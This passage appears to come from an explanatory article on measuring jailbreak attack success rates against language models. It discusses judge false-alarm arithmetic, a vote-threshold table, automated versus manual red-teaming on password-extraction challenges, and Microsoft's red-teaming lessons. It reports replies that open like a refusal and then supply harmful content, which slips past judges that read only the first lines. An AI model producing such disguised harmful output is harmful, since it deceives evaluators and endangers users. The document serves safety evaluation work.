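| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

Finding one such combination by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated $14,000 or more.

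Fable 5's zero in FAR.AI's test is compatible with its 2.72% in the Italian study, because a model can fail on scattered requests without having a weakness that attackers can exploit reliably. Opus 4.8 also scored zero in FAR.AI's test, so the test does not show the difference between the two models. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which were among the most successful in the Italian study. Even if the 1,000 random combinations were a fair sample, a result of zero means that up to about 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations could still pass.

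### How judge errors distort the rate

When real failures are rare, even a good judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a target truly fails in 2% of 10,000 attempts, and the judge catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 3% of the good replies.

| | Judge says failure | Judge says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good replies | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
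| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The reported ASR is about 4.7%, more than twice the true rate, and 62% of the reported failures are false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues write the general rule as

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where α is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. If the developer halves the true rate to 1%, the reported ASR falls only from 4.7% to 3.9%. A perfect target would still score 3%.

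A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This recovers the true 2% in the example. But if the tester believed that the judge wrongly flagged 4% of good replies, when the true figure is 3%, the corrected rate would be 0.9%. At low failure rates, the accuracy of the correction depends mainly on how accurately the tester has estimated the judge's false alarm rate.

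*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies from HarmBench. Precision is the share of flagged replies that people also labeled harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flagged. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the number of harmful replies.

| Judge | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Replies called harmful (%) |
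|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45 |
| HarmBench's own classifier | 83.5 | 97.4 | 53 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0 | 64.8 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 17.4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9 | 5.9 | 3 |

The same replies would produce an attack success rate anywhere from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The three general-purpose judges were small models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger judges may well do better.

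Gao recommends multiplying the reported attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision. In the worked example, precision is 180/474, or 38%, which gives a corrected ASR of 1.8%. The method works only if the precision comes from a similar test, because precision falls as failures become rarer. HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless replies in Gao's sample. If it had the same error rates on a target that truly fails 2% of the time, it would flag about 18% of replies, and its precision would drop from 83.5% to 11%. The real error would probably be smaller, since most replies in such a test are plain refusals that a judge can easily recognise.

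### How strict should the judges be?

The Italian researchers kept each judge's verdict, so they could recalculate their results for other thresholds.

| Judges who must call the reply harmful | Fable 5, ASR (%) | Opus 4.8, ASR (%) | Fable 5.1, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 4.45 | 10.39 | 9.91 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 4.13 | 9.91 | 9.75 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 3.53 | 8.68 | 9.35 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 2.72 | 5.76 | 8.19 |
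| All 5 | 0.82 | 1.37 | 4.11 |

Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate at every vote threshold. Opus 4.8 has the highest rate when one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest when three or more are required. The judges differed widely. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of the flagged replies harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20.0% harmful.

The panel can remove false alarms but cannot find failures that the first scorer missed. People did not check its verdicts on a large scale. In a small sample of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the replies opened like a refusal or a lesson in defence and then supplied the harmful content, so a judge that read only the first lines would have passed them as safe.

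Agreement among judges does not prove that they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compares four specialised judges with human labels on replies from four open-weight models under attack. On a balanced sample, the judges did only slightly better than a coin toss, and on some requests they were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms. It could sample up to 10,000 replies per request, giving the judge many chances to make a mistake.

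The sample included only replies that another judge had already flagged, so it contained few easy refusals. The judges would score better on a full set of replies. The warning is also relevant to the Italian study, whose panel judged only flagged replies, though its judges are much newer.

A judge can also make different errors on different targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail 50% of the time and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's replies. The judge misses more failures from one model and raises more false alarms about the other, so their expected attack success rates are 46% and 60%. The judge's overall accuracy would not show this difference.

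### Do automated attacks succeed more often than manual ones?

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 challenges on Crucible, a website run by their company, Dreadnode. The data cover February 2024 to March 2025. In some challenges, for example, users must get a model to reveal a hidden password. A program can check whether the password is right, so judge error is much less of a problem than in tests of harmful replies.

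Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Each user's work on one challenge counts as a single case, however many messages the user sent. In the same data, only 1.97% of individual messages succeeded, while users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried.

| Approach to a challenge | Solved (%) |
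|---|---|
| Entirely manual | 47.6 |
| Manual and automated | 63.1 |
| Entirely automated | 76.9 |

Only 347 cases, about 5% of the total, used automation, and 187 of those also included manual work. The comparison does not show that automation caused the higher success rate. People who can write a program may also be better at attacking models, and those who bother to write one may be more determined. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so persistence alone could explain much of the gap. The researchers also used message count to classify sessions, labelling those with more than 1,000 messages automated and those with ten or fewer manual.

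Manual solutions were quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones, but this comparison has a similar problem, because few people would write a program for a challenge they could solve by hand in two minutes. "Automated" here also includes simple scripts that try many variations, so the result is weak evidence about attacker models specifically.

FAR.AI's results suggest that human judgement still adds a lot to automated testing. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided combinations passed the 75% mark, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The two approaches' success rates were closely correlated across models and subjects, so the experts were mostly exploiting the same weak areas more effectively.

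### Red teaming and standard tests

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, argue from their work at Microsoft that red teaming is not benchmarking. A benchmark measures already defined kinds of harm, while a red team also looks for new ones. For example, the Microsoft team connected a language model to speech software to test whether it could carry out a scam in a spoken conversation. Showing that it could was useful even without an attack success rate.

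They also stress that risk depends on where a model is used. The same model may do little harm as a writing assistant and a great deal when it summarises patients' records. They think a harmful reply is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to obtain it, but an ASR counts both equally. Microsoft uses automation to cover more risks and to estimate how often a failure recurs, and relies on specialists to judge replies about subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity.

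Bullwinkel and colleagues still see benchmarks as a useful complement because they make it easy to compare models on the same data. HarmBench, a standard test that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues released in 2024, supplies 400 test requests and a trained judge. Two teams that use both and allow the same number of tries can compare their results far more reliably than teams that each write their own prompts. HarmBench also includes human-labelled replies, which let outsiders such as Gao measure the judge's errors.

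HarmBench is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of the leading models, because it focuses on single text messages and developers have had years to train against its public requests. A tester can keep the advantages of a standard test by fixing the requests and the judges while letting the attacker adapt, as the Italian researchers did. Reports should state at least the following before anyone compares their failure rates.

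| What to state | Example: Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in the study by AI4I |
|---|---|
| Goals | The same 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories |
| Attacks | The same two families and the same attacker model |
| Target | Model version, reached without the extra safeguards of a finished product |
| Tries | Up to three rounds in one family, one prompt in the other |
| What the rate counts | Attempts, two per request, including those with empty replies |
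| Judge and threshold | Four of five models, after a first scorer |
| Judge's errors on each target | Unknown, as people checked only small samples |
| Counts | 426 and 902 failures, each in 15,652 attempts |
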